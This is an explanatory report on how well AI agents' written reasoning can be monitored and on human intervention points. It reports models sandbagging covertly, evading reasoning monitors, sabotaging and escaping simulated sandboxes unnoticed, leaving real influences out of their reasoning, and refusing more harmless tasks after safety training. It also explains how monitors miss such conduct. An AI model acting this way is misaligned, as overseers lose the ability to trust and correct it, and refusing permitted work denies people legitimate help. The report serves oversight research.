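*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical flaw in intervention tests. The researchers run the agent on each problem 30 times with a hint and 30 times without it, then keep the problem if the hinted behaviour is more common with the hint. A hint that does nothing will pass this filter about half the time by chance, and the monitor then gets a lower score for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

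This had affected one of OpenAI's results, a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in which monitorability seemed to fall late in training. By then the models had mostly stopped sandbagging, so many of the apparent cases were due to chance. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this change, too few valid problems remained late in training to report a score.

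They also explain why they measure monitorability instead of faithfulness, which is how fully the reasoning represents what the model computed. A model doing a long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its reasoning is then incomplete, but a monitor can still follow it, because missing steps matter only when the monitor cannot fill them in.

### When necessary reasoning leaves out the reason

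Korbak and colleagues' case for monitoring hard tasks is that the model must write out its reasoning and that the writing will then contain what a monitor needs, though they acknowledged that necessary reasoning might omit something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) accepts the first claim but disputes the second. It mainly argues against a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, which attributed earlier monitoring failures to easy tasks, where a model can settle on an answer internally and write a justification afterwards.

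To rule out that explanation, Bürger and colleagues looked at problems that a model got right less than 1% of the time without written reasoning. In one set, the model had to diagnose thyroid conditions from details such as age, sex and laboratory results. The researchers removed one detail at a time and measured how much the model's answers changed, using up to 2,000 reasoning traces for each version.

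If the model gives the correct diagnosis with probability p₁ when it sees a detail and p₀ when it doesn't, the detail influenced at least this share of its correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁

Let A be the share of correct answers for which the model's reasoning actively uses the detail. The monitorability score is

M = A ÷ R, up to a maximum of 1

For example, suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. Knowing the patient's sex then influenced at least 20% of its correct answers. If the model uses that information in its reasoning for only 2% of those correct answers, M is 0.1.

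With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either as a factor in its reasoning, even though it could not have reached those diagnoses without reasoning. In all four models they tested, the researchers found cases where monitoring failed even though the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer.

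#### Necessary for what?

A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task but not for the part a monitor cares about. It might have to write out a conversion of laboratory values, for instance, and then take the patient's age into account internally. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels:

- Level 0: the model may not need written reasoning at all.
- Level 1: it needs written reasoning to reach the answer, but might handle the monitored factor separately.
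- Level 2: it cannot handle the monitored factor separately from the reasoning.
- Level 3: it has to spend a sustained stretch of its reasoning mainly on that factor.

To see whether the failures went beyond level 1, they took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the answer had settled. They then added the patient's sex to the record and had the model answer immediately. Adding it at that point had only about 7% of its usual effect. The thyroxine entry had about 14%. Both details therefore had their effect mostly by changing the reasoning, although the model did not present them as factors in it.

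Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3 if the stretch is long enough, though they did not test this. If they are right, a monitor would be better at catching an agent's elaborate plan to steal a password than its slight bias towards one supplier when comparing quotes. The agent has to work out the plan, but the bias could influence many small judgements without the agent ever mentioning it.

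The experiments used harmless classification tasks and models with no more than 31 billion parameters. The score also has a weakness, because a model could get full marks by claiming that every detail mattered. The results still show that necessary reasoning can omit an important influence, which refutes the general claim.

### Does the reasoning drive the action?

If a model chose its action first and then wrote a justification, replacing the justification would not change the action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and it reasoned before every move.

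The researchers gave the model a description of one situation, followed by reasoning it had written in another, where it had chosen a different move. They then made it choose immediately. On average, the model gave the move it had chosen after that reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on how much of the reasoning they included, and gave the move it had originally chosen in the described situation only 0.13 to 0.17.

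Adding a single sentence could also change the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added one claiming that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

The model often settled on a move well before it wrote the decision down. When it was made to choose at many points during its reasoning, its choice typically stopped changing about halfway through. An explicit written commitment to a move could be identified in 753 cases, and in all but one of them the choice had settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens.

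This does not contradict the transplant experiment. The early part of the reasoning can determine the choice before the model states it, and the rest may add little. A monitor that waits for the model to write something like "I will go left" will therefore detect the decision later than it could. Making the model answer early, as the researchers did, could reveal the choice sooner, but only to someone who can interrupt its reasoning.

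These results come from one model in a simple game, and inserted text may affect a model differently from text it would have written itself. They are good evidence that reasoning can drive an action, but not that it accurately reports the action's causes. In Bürger and colleagues' experiments, the patient's sex shaped the reasoning without appearing in it as a factor.

### Reading signals inside the model

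Researchers can also look for a decision in a model's internal activity. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained simple detectors to predict two mistakes: calling a tool when no available tool would help, and failing to call one the task required. They compared the model's activity just before it started reasoning and at the end.

The detector's average precision on needless tool calls by Qwen3-4B rose from 0.083 before the model's reasoning to 0.676 at the end of it. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks real mistakes above other cases, and a perfect detector scores 1. The low starting score suggests that the decision to make the call formed during the reasoning rather than when the model first processed the request.

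Missed calls were easier to predict from the start. The score rose by only 0.12, to 0.948, so the request itself largely determined whether the model would fail to use a tool. When Ke and colleagues turned reasoning off, they could also easily detect needless calls before the model wrote anything. The point at which a decision forms therefore depends on the type of mistake and on whether the model reasons first.

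Like the transplant experiment, this result suggests that reasoning can be part of making a decision. However, Ke and colleagues read the model's internal activity instead of its words, so the result does not show that a person reading the trace would have noticed the decision. For these detectors, they also left out requests where the model made the mistake in only some of eight attempts, and those would probably be harder to predict.

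Tatsat and Shater apply a similar idea to multi-step agents. Before each action, one detector estimates whether the agent needs a tool and another estimates how risky the next tool call is. They count most reading as low risk, limited changes as medium risk, and logging in, contacting outsiders or running dangerous commands as high risk. A harness could use these estimates to allow an action, send it for review or block it.

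Such detectors could warn of a risky action even if the model writes nothing suspicious. But they detect only what their developers trained them to detect, and a risk score does not show what the agent is trying to do. Tatsat and Shater accepted somewhat less accurate predictions to get signals that a person can inspect and label. They checked which signals affected the detector's output, but not whether those signals caused the agent's actions.

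### When thinking moves into tools

According to one argument, a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks because the text serves as its working memory. But an agent can also have a program do a calculation, save notes in a file or ask another agent for help, so some of the thinking behind an action may never appear in its reasoning trace.

Suppose the checkout agent writes, "Run a script to find the best connection limit and apply it." The script tries every limit from 20 to 100 and chooses the one with the fastest checkout. It doesn't account for stock updates, so it picks 90 and some stock updates fail. The agent's reasoning looks sensible, and a monitor that reads only that reasoning cannot see the mistake, which is in the script's definition of "best".

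| Where the agent does the work | What a reasoning monitor sees | What an action monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| A script written in the tool call | The script's stated purpose | The whole script |
| A script saved earlier or downloaded | The script's stated purpose | The command that runs it, but not the contents unless it opens the file |
| Notes in a file | A mention of the notes, at most | The notes, when the agent writes or reads them |
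| A search query | The reason for the search | The query, which may show what the agent suspects |
| A request to another agent | The reason for asking | The request and the reply, but not the other agent's reasoning |

When an agent uses tools, a monitor that reads only its actions can see some of its thinking as well as the effects of that thinking. A monitor that also reads the agent's reasoning can compare a script's code with the purpose the agent stated for it. It may also need to open files, keep track of what the agent wrote much earlier and follow work across several agents. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents shared their work on a message board, so no single agent's reasoning contained the whole plan.

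Moving work into a script can also make it easier to check. A reviewer can see from the code exactly which limits the agent will try and how it will choose between them, while written reasoning may be vague or leave out a factor that mattered. The reviewer can also run the script on a copy of the shop and see the result before the agent uses it on the live one. This helps less when the script is very long or calls another model whose reasoning nobody recorded.

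### Who can read the reasoning?

Many providers do not show customers a model's raw reasoning but may still monitor it themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it was monitoring the model's hidden reasoning in everyday use for signs of deception and harmful intent. According to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), no developer of leading models had explicitly said this before.

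The company that runs the harness may get much less information. The table shows how its options depend on what the provider supplies.

| What the provider supplies | Who can read the raw reasoning | What the harness's operator can monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The full reasoning | The provider and the operator | Reasoning and actions |
| A summary | The provider | Actions and the summary |
| Encrypted reasoning | The provider | Actions |
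| The model itself, to run on the operator's computers | The operator | Reasoning, actions and internal activity |

Encryption lets a model keep its earlier reasoning without revealing it to the operator. The harness stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with the next observation, and the provider decrypts it for the model. This avoids the performance loss that MiniMax found when applications dropped the reasoning.

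A summary may show an agent's general approach, but it can leave out the one sentence a monitor needs, such as a remark that the agent has no permission. OpenAI's results for monitors that read the full reasoning may therefore not hold for monitors that read summaries. For comparison with its own models, OpenAI chose other models whose full reasoning was available, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking. Guan and colleagues have released many of the tests so that other developers can measure and report the monitorability of their own models.

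When a provider hides an agent's reasoning from users, it also separates that reasoning from knowledge that would help a monitor interpret it. The provider can read an agent's reasoning for changing a shop's database, but may not know whether the database is a disposable copy or the one that handles customers' orders. The shop's owner knows this but may see only the command and a short summary, so neither has everything needed to judge the change.

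Publishing all reasoning would close that gap. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to do this, but they warn that developers would then face legal and reputational pressure to train models to write reasoning that looks safe. That training might make the reasoning less informative without improving the models' behavior.

Outside investigators can sometimes read reasoning that isn't public. Reading the agents' transcripts helped METR work out their motives, but only after the Hugging Face attack was over.

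## Is written reasoning becoming a weaker guide to what agents do?

Even full access to an agent's reasoning helps only if the reasoning contains what a monitor needs. This used to be likely because language models had to write out long reasoning to solve hard problems and had little control over what they wrote. Newer models are less limited in both ways. The clearest evidence comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

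Unwritten reasoning is problem-solving that a model does without writing the steps in its reasoning trace. Researchers use "controllability" to mean a model's ability to shape what the trace contains, for instance by leaving a subject out.

Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's checkout infers that the backup settings may contain the administrator's password. If it can work this out internally, it may open the file without writing anything, and a monitor can judge only the tool call. If it can control what it writes in its reasoning, it may write that it is checking when the last backup ran. That could be worse for the monitor than no written reasoning, because it gives the tool call an innocent explanation.

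### How researchers measure the two abilities

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this with 43 benchmarks and expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a six-minute horizon may itself answer in a second, because the horizon measures how difficult the problems are.

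The answer has to be short, such as a single number, because otherwise the model could work through the problem in the answer itself. Redwood Research worries that models that reason without writing it out may also come to think less like humans, because text no longer constrains their reasoning.

OpenAI's CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks, measures how well models can control their written reasoning. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain relevant words. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

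OpenAI uses harmless instructions, such as writing in lowercase, as a stand-in because it is hard to test directly whether a model with bad aims of its own could hide them. A model might be better or worse at hiding its aims than at following these instructions, so the score could understate or overstate that ability.

### The change during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on following instructions about how to write their reasoning. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them about a monitor raised their scores only slightly.

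Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. During one training run on mathematics, a small open-weight model's score fell more than tenfold. OpenAI concluded that control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low. It therefore began reporting them for new models as an early warning.

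The scores rose sharply within six months. The table shows results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by UK AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Control (UK AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (UK AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

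In one example, OpenAI gave the models a trivia question and told them to think about anything else. The reasoning traces from GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol contained debate about the instruction and a possible answer. Astra's trace described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and the model then answered correctly. A trivia question needs little reasoning, but Astra's trace gave readers no information about where the answer came from.

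OpenAI compares traces of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra is hard to monitor* that this comparison understates the change, since Astra can fit the same reasoning into fewer words.

UK AISI cautions that its time horizon estimate for Astra may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. It also ran out of time to test Astra's monitorability as an agent, and OpenAI reported scores for Astra's control over its written reasoning only on question-answering. An agent that reasons between tool calls often writes many short passages, which are easier for it to control than one long passage, but these tests do not show whether Astra could maintain that control over a whole trajectory.

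UK AISI also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with some phrases whose meaning is unclear. Preliminary evidence suggests that its reasoning gets harder to read in the later turns of a task. UK AISI found the summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the raw reasoning unreliable, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Is this only one model?

UK AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, charities and universities. They warned that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported results from the institute's tests of new models in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties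 that monitorability depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (roughly, "AI has learned mental arithmetic and can evade monitoring?"; 凤凰网科技, 2026) reports from the December figures that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning was about 40 minutes, while the highest among earlier models was about 6 minutes. When researchers told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

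UK AISI also tested monitors with access only to models' actions by telling the monitored models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that UK AISI identified only by the codename DERWENT reached 32%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The developer's safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The result still suggests that if written reasoning becomes less useful, watching actions alone will not fully make up for it.

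### What the monitors caught and missed

A monitor may still work despite more unwritten reasoning and better control, so OpenAI also tested monitors directly. Under ordinary conditions, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning did worse at most reasoning lengths than one that read only GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less. Astra's traces were more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or toned down the evidence the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more.

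The gap remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions. In both, the researchers' change to the task shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified each answer in its reasoning as if the change had played no part. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in thyroid diagnoses.

A monitor given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This improvement was partly real, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them, and partly the result of flaws in the tests. A monitor given both reasoning and actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, though much better than one given actions alone.

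#### When the model knows about the monitor

OpenAI then instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning detected every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention the monitor. When a sentence in the instructions mentioned it, Astra wrote substantially less and the monitor detected fewer attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to avoid detection. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions detected every attack.

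The results were similar when OpenAI asked Astra to secretly sabotage a copy of its own systems. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. It almost never succeeded against a sensitive monitor that saw everything, although it sometimes kept the company's everyday monitoring system from raising its most urgent alert.

#### When there is no incriminating action

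Seeing everything helps a monitor much less with sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. OpenAI told models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that looked for sandbagging in their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's.

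The everyday monitoring system caught almost none of these errors from either model, even though it was given the full trajectory. On programming tasks, it caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so only the reasoning could reveal the difference. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

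OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitors, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff, the company's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But a less monitorable model may also get fewer flags for the same behaviour. Mowshowitz argues that some of OpenAI's other evidence for Astra's good conduct has the same problem, because it depends on reading Astra's reasoning.

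### Does hard misbehaviour still have to show?

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside text about something else, an important kind of concealment. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve, and asked the model to solve one secretly while doing an ordinary programming job. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics in its reasoning and actions detected this every time.

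OpenAI infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a model can use written reasoning for the innocent parts of a bad plan. He compares the model to someone plotting a revolution with a notebook that the secret police will read. The plotter can still write down train times and the price of eggs, as long as the notes never mention the revolution.

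In OpenAI's test, the mathematics was the forbidden activity, so any written working revealed the violation. The checkout agent, by contrast, could write pages of honest analysis of the database without writing down its decision to use someone else's password. The test is therefore good evidence against one kind of hidden reasoning, but it does not show that every complicated piece of misbehaviour will leave a recognisable trace.

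### Why did it happen?

The cause matters because some causes would be much easier to fix than others. Researchers have suggested four possible causes: general improvements in capability, a change in the network's design, accidental grading of reasoning during training, and training data that discusses monitoring.

#### General capability

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and perplexity measures how well it does this. For a text of N tokens, it is

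perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ ln p(i)]

where p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next at position *i*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after this first stage of training were better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. The study calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

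The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and calls on all leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, the problem is hard to avoid, because the purpose of that stage of training is to lower perplexity.

Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence. Mowshowitz accepts that this explains part of it. But Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is about 30 minutes, and he would have expected 5 to 9 minutes if it had improved in line with Astra's general abilities. Contaminated test problems could account for some of the difference.

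#### Recurrent depth

A Transformer normally uses each of its layers once per token. A model with recurrent depth runs some of them several times. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them three times does 100 layers' worth of work for each token. It can therefore take more reasoning steps without writing them down.

News that Astra used this technique caused alarm. According to Mowshowitz, Astra uses only a small amount of it, and OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the network do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. This does not settle how much those changes contributed to Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's November study found that some changes of this kind can improve unwritten reasoning.

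Outsiders need more information to settle this question. Redwood Research (2026) therefore proposes that AI companies regularly publish externally verified reports on how much hidden reasoning their designs allow and whether their agents can communicate with each other in forms other than text.

#### Accidental grading

If training rewards or penalises what a model writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind. But Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced it. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is accidentally teaching control. He notes that Claude models used to have much more control than OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic had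 accidentally trained on their reasoning.

OpenAI's statement covers only direct pressure on a model's reasoning. Rewards for final answers might also affect how the model writes its reasoning, since the same network produces both.

Reinforcement learning does not always make reasoning less informative. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in the models of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on tasks with checkable answers can improve monitorability, even though the reward does not include it. The details of the training therefore seem to matter more than whether a developer uses reinforcement learning.

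#### Training data about monitoring

People increasingly write online about how AI companies read their models' reasoning. A model trained on that text could learn to expect a monitor and write its reasoning accordingly. Mowshowitz suggests this as a possible cause and complains that OpenAI did not consider it.

No published experiment shows that this happened to Astra, but training data can have this effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) studies a model whose reasoning became harder to monitor after training on synthetic documents.

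All four causes could have contributed. A developer could address three of them by removing accidental grading, filtering its training data, or choosing a design without recurrent depth, though the last would probably reduce performance. It could remove the effect of general capability only by making the model less capable. OpenAI is still investigating whether it can reverse the increase in control in future models.

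### Repairing or replacing written reasoning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that argued for monitoring reasoning. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to report changes like the one in Astra. Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

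One response is to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar add a training stage that rewards a high value of

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here C is the reasoning, Y is the model's output and H measures uncertainty. The mutual information I(C; Y) is large when knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The reward does not depend on a monitor's assessment, so it does not directly train the model to fool one.

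Bakker and Anwar tried this on models that had become less monitorable after being trained to write shorter reasoning, trained against a monitor, or trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in every case. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that had not lost monitorability. However, reasoning can make an answer easy to predict and still omit what caused it. For example, a model could argue at length for a thyroid diagnosis, making it easy to guess, without mentioning that the patient's sex had influenced it.

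Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning, according to draganover, and OpenAI is investigating monitors that use internal activity.

Such a monitor could in principle detect reasoning that a model never wrote down, but its findings would be hard to check because there is no written version to compare them with.

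OpenAI is also considering "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. Confessions would be most useful for misbehaviour such as sandbagging, which is hard to detect from a model's actions, but a model that is trying to deceive its developers may not confess honestly. UK AISI concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

OpenAI has said it will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in situations outside their training. It did not specify that limit in the system card, but promised more detail in the following months.

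## When and how can people intervene?

Detecting a problem helps only if someone can still do something about it. People can approve an agent's plan, approve its actions one at a time, interrupt it while it works, undo what it did, or review the record afterwards. People who step in later know more about what the agent is doing but can prevent less of it.

| Point of intervention | What the person sees | What the person can stop | How replanning weakens it |
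|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | Any step, before work begins | The agent may replace the approved steps |
| Approving single actions | One tool call, perhaps with a reason | That call | The call may belong to a plan nobody has seen |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions as they happen | Steps that have not run yet | A sensible change of plan can look like a mistake, and the reverse |
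| Undoing | The results of an action | Lasting damage, if the action is reversible | Later steps may depend on the one to be undone |
| Reviewing afterwards | The trajectory | A repeat of the same failure | The record may not explain why the plan changed |

### Approving a plan

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, lets people approve an agent's plan while still allowing the agent to replan. A lead agent writes a list of steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Editing lets users add what they know. For example, if the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft officially sells it can change that step.

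The lead agent regularly checks whether the plan still works. If it decides the plan needs to change, it writes a new one and asks the user to approve it. By contrast, the agents that Otani and colleagues tested replaced failed plans without asking anyone.

However, the lead agent decides when a new plan is needed. If it doesn't notice that the work has departed from the plan, the user gets no new plan to approve. The steps in a plan are also broad. One sample plan is to find the latest papers on a subject and then put their details in a spreadsheet, which leaves the agent to choose every search and click.

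#### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Three of the six plans had flaws. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

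Getting involved helped people repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, but it did not improve the calibration of their trust, which He and colleagues counted as good when a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The researchers had expected that editing a plan would make people more critical of it, much as debugging does with a program. They suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong. Involvement also took a lot of mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and sometimes made the plan worse.

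Some flaws depended on how the software worked. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so it could drop an action when a step called for two. A tutorial explained this rule, but a plan that broke it could still read well.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested people's judgement of plans more directly. They had language models write two plans for each of 300 maths and trivia questions. The 126 participants chose the plan they thought would help them more, then were randomly assigned one of the two to follow. The researchers used participants' accuracy and speed, adjusted for skill, to measure how helpful each plan was.

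The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen. When a GPT-4o agent carried out the same plans, the plan people preferred was the better one for the agent 55% of the time in maths and 49% in trivia. The agent test is the closest comparison to plan approval, because a person judges the plan and an agent executes it.

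People tended to prefer short plans, and for trivia questions they liked plans that repeated words from the question. For one maths question, everyone preferred a neatly structured plan that led to the wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

Other flaws appeared only when someone tried the plan. One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces. Most participants preferred a plan with a single search, but one person who tried it got an irrelevant page from the search tool. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two smaller searches, got the answer right.

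Nobody in this study was looking for dangerous steps. A reviewer may be much better at noticing that a plan deletes a database than at choosing between two ways to search for a fact. Plan approval therefore seems better suited to ruling out unacceptable steps than to predicting whether a plan will work.

### Approving single actions

If the harness requires a person's approval before every tool call, the person also reviews steps the agent added after replanning. The owner of the online shop would see the command to raise the checkout's connection limit from 20 to 40 and could refuse it. But the owner would also have to approve each request to read a log file.

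People who receive many permission requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless, but someone who almost always clicks "approve" can easily do so without looking.

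Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't measure whether users interrupted in time to prevent harm.

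Replanning makes individual requests harder to judge. A request to read the shop's backup settings looks routine if the owner doesn't know that the agent now plans to search them for the administrator's password. Showing the current plan and its latest change beside each request would help, provided the agent reports both accurately.

#### Asking only before irreversible steps

A harness can reduce the number of requests by asking only about actions that someone could not undo. In Magentic-UI, developers give each type of action one of three labels:

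- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the harness asks the user.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page: the harness runs the action.
- Possibly irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask.

If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, they could save people a lot of work. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls made through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 250 calls would ask for approval twice, and the user would have more time to read each request.

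The design depends on the labels being right. For example, a button may save a draft or send a payment, and Magentic-UI's language model has to judge which from what it knows about the action. It can therefore miss a dangerous step or ask about a harmless one.

Anthropic went further with an "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which a classifier decides whether to block actions, so the user doesn't have to approve most of them. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Auto mode is safer than automatically approving everything, but a person who carefully read each request might catch more.

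### Training agents to check themselves

Agents can also learn to check their own actions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for this called MOSAIC. At each step, the agent writes a plan and can add a separate, labelled passage about safety. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses to continue. A refusal ends the run and includes a written reason.

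The agent can run this check after any observation, so it can respond to a danger that did not appear in the original request. Someone who approved only the first plan could not do that.

To train an agent, Agarwal and colleagues had it attempt each task four times. Another language model compared every pair of attempts and chose the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earned 1 point for each comparison it won and 0.5 for a tie, up to a maximum of 3. The total reward was

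R = r_align + r_format − p_length

where r_align is the score from these comparisons, r_format rewards correctly structured output, and p_length penalises turns of more than 400 tokens. Comparing attempts gives the agent something to learn from even when all four are acceptable. A simple pass or fail would give them all the same score.

The table shows how four models changed with training. The last column covers attacks hidden in the results of tool calls.

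| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Hidden attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% to 87% | 13% to 15% | 40% to 33% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% to 89% | 13% to 23% | 46% to 43% |
| Phi-4 | 94% to 88% | 43% to 19% | 28% to 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% to 98% | 34% to 39% | 30% to 18% |

Phi-4 became more useful because it refused fewer harmless tasks, but it became less safe. The other three models resisted hidden attacks better after training, though they refused more harmless tasks. Most of these results come from one training run per model. When the researchers repeated Qwen2.5-7B's training six times, its refusal rate for harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%.

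The labelled safety passage seems to help the model refuse harmful tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused 59% of harmful tasks instead of 87%. However, fewer hidden attacks succeeded against the model trained without it.

A labelled passage also shows reviewers where to look, but the agents did not always write one. After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one in 72% of turns on one benchmark, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking in only 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues found that Qwen3 included its safety reasoning in its ordinary reasoning instead.

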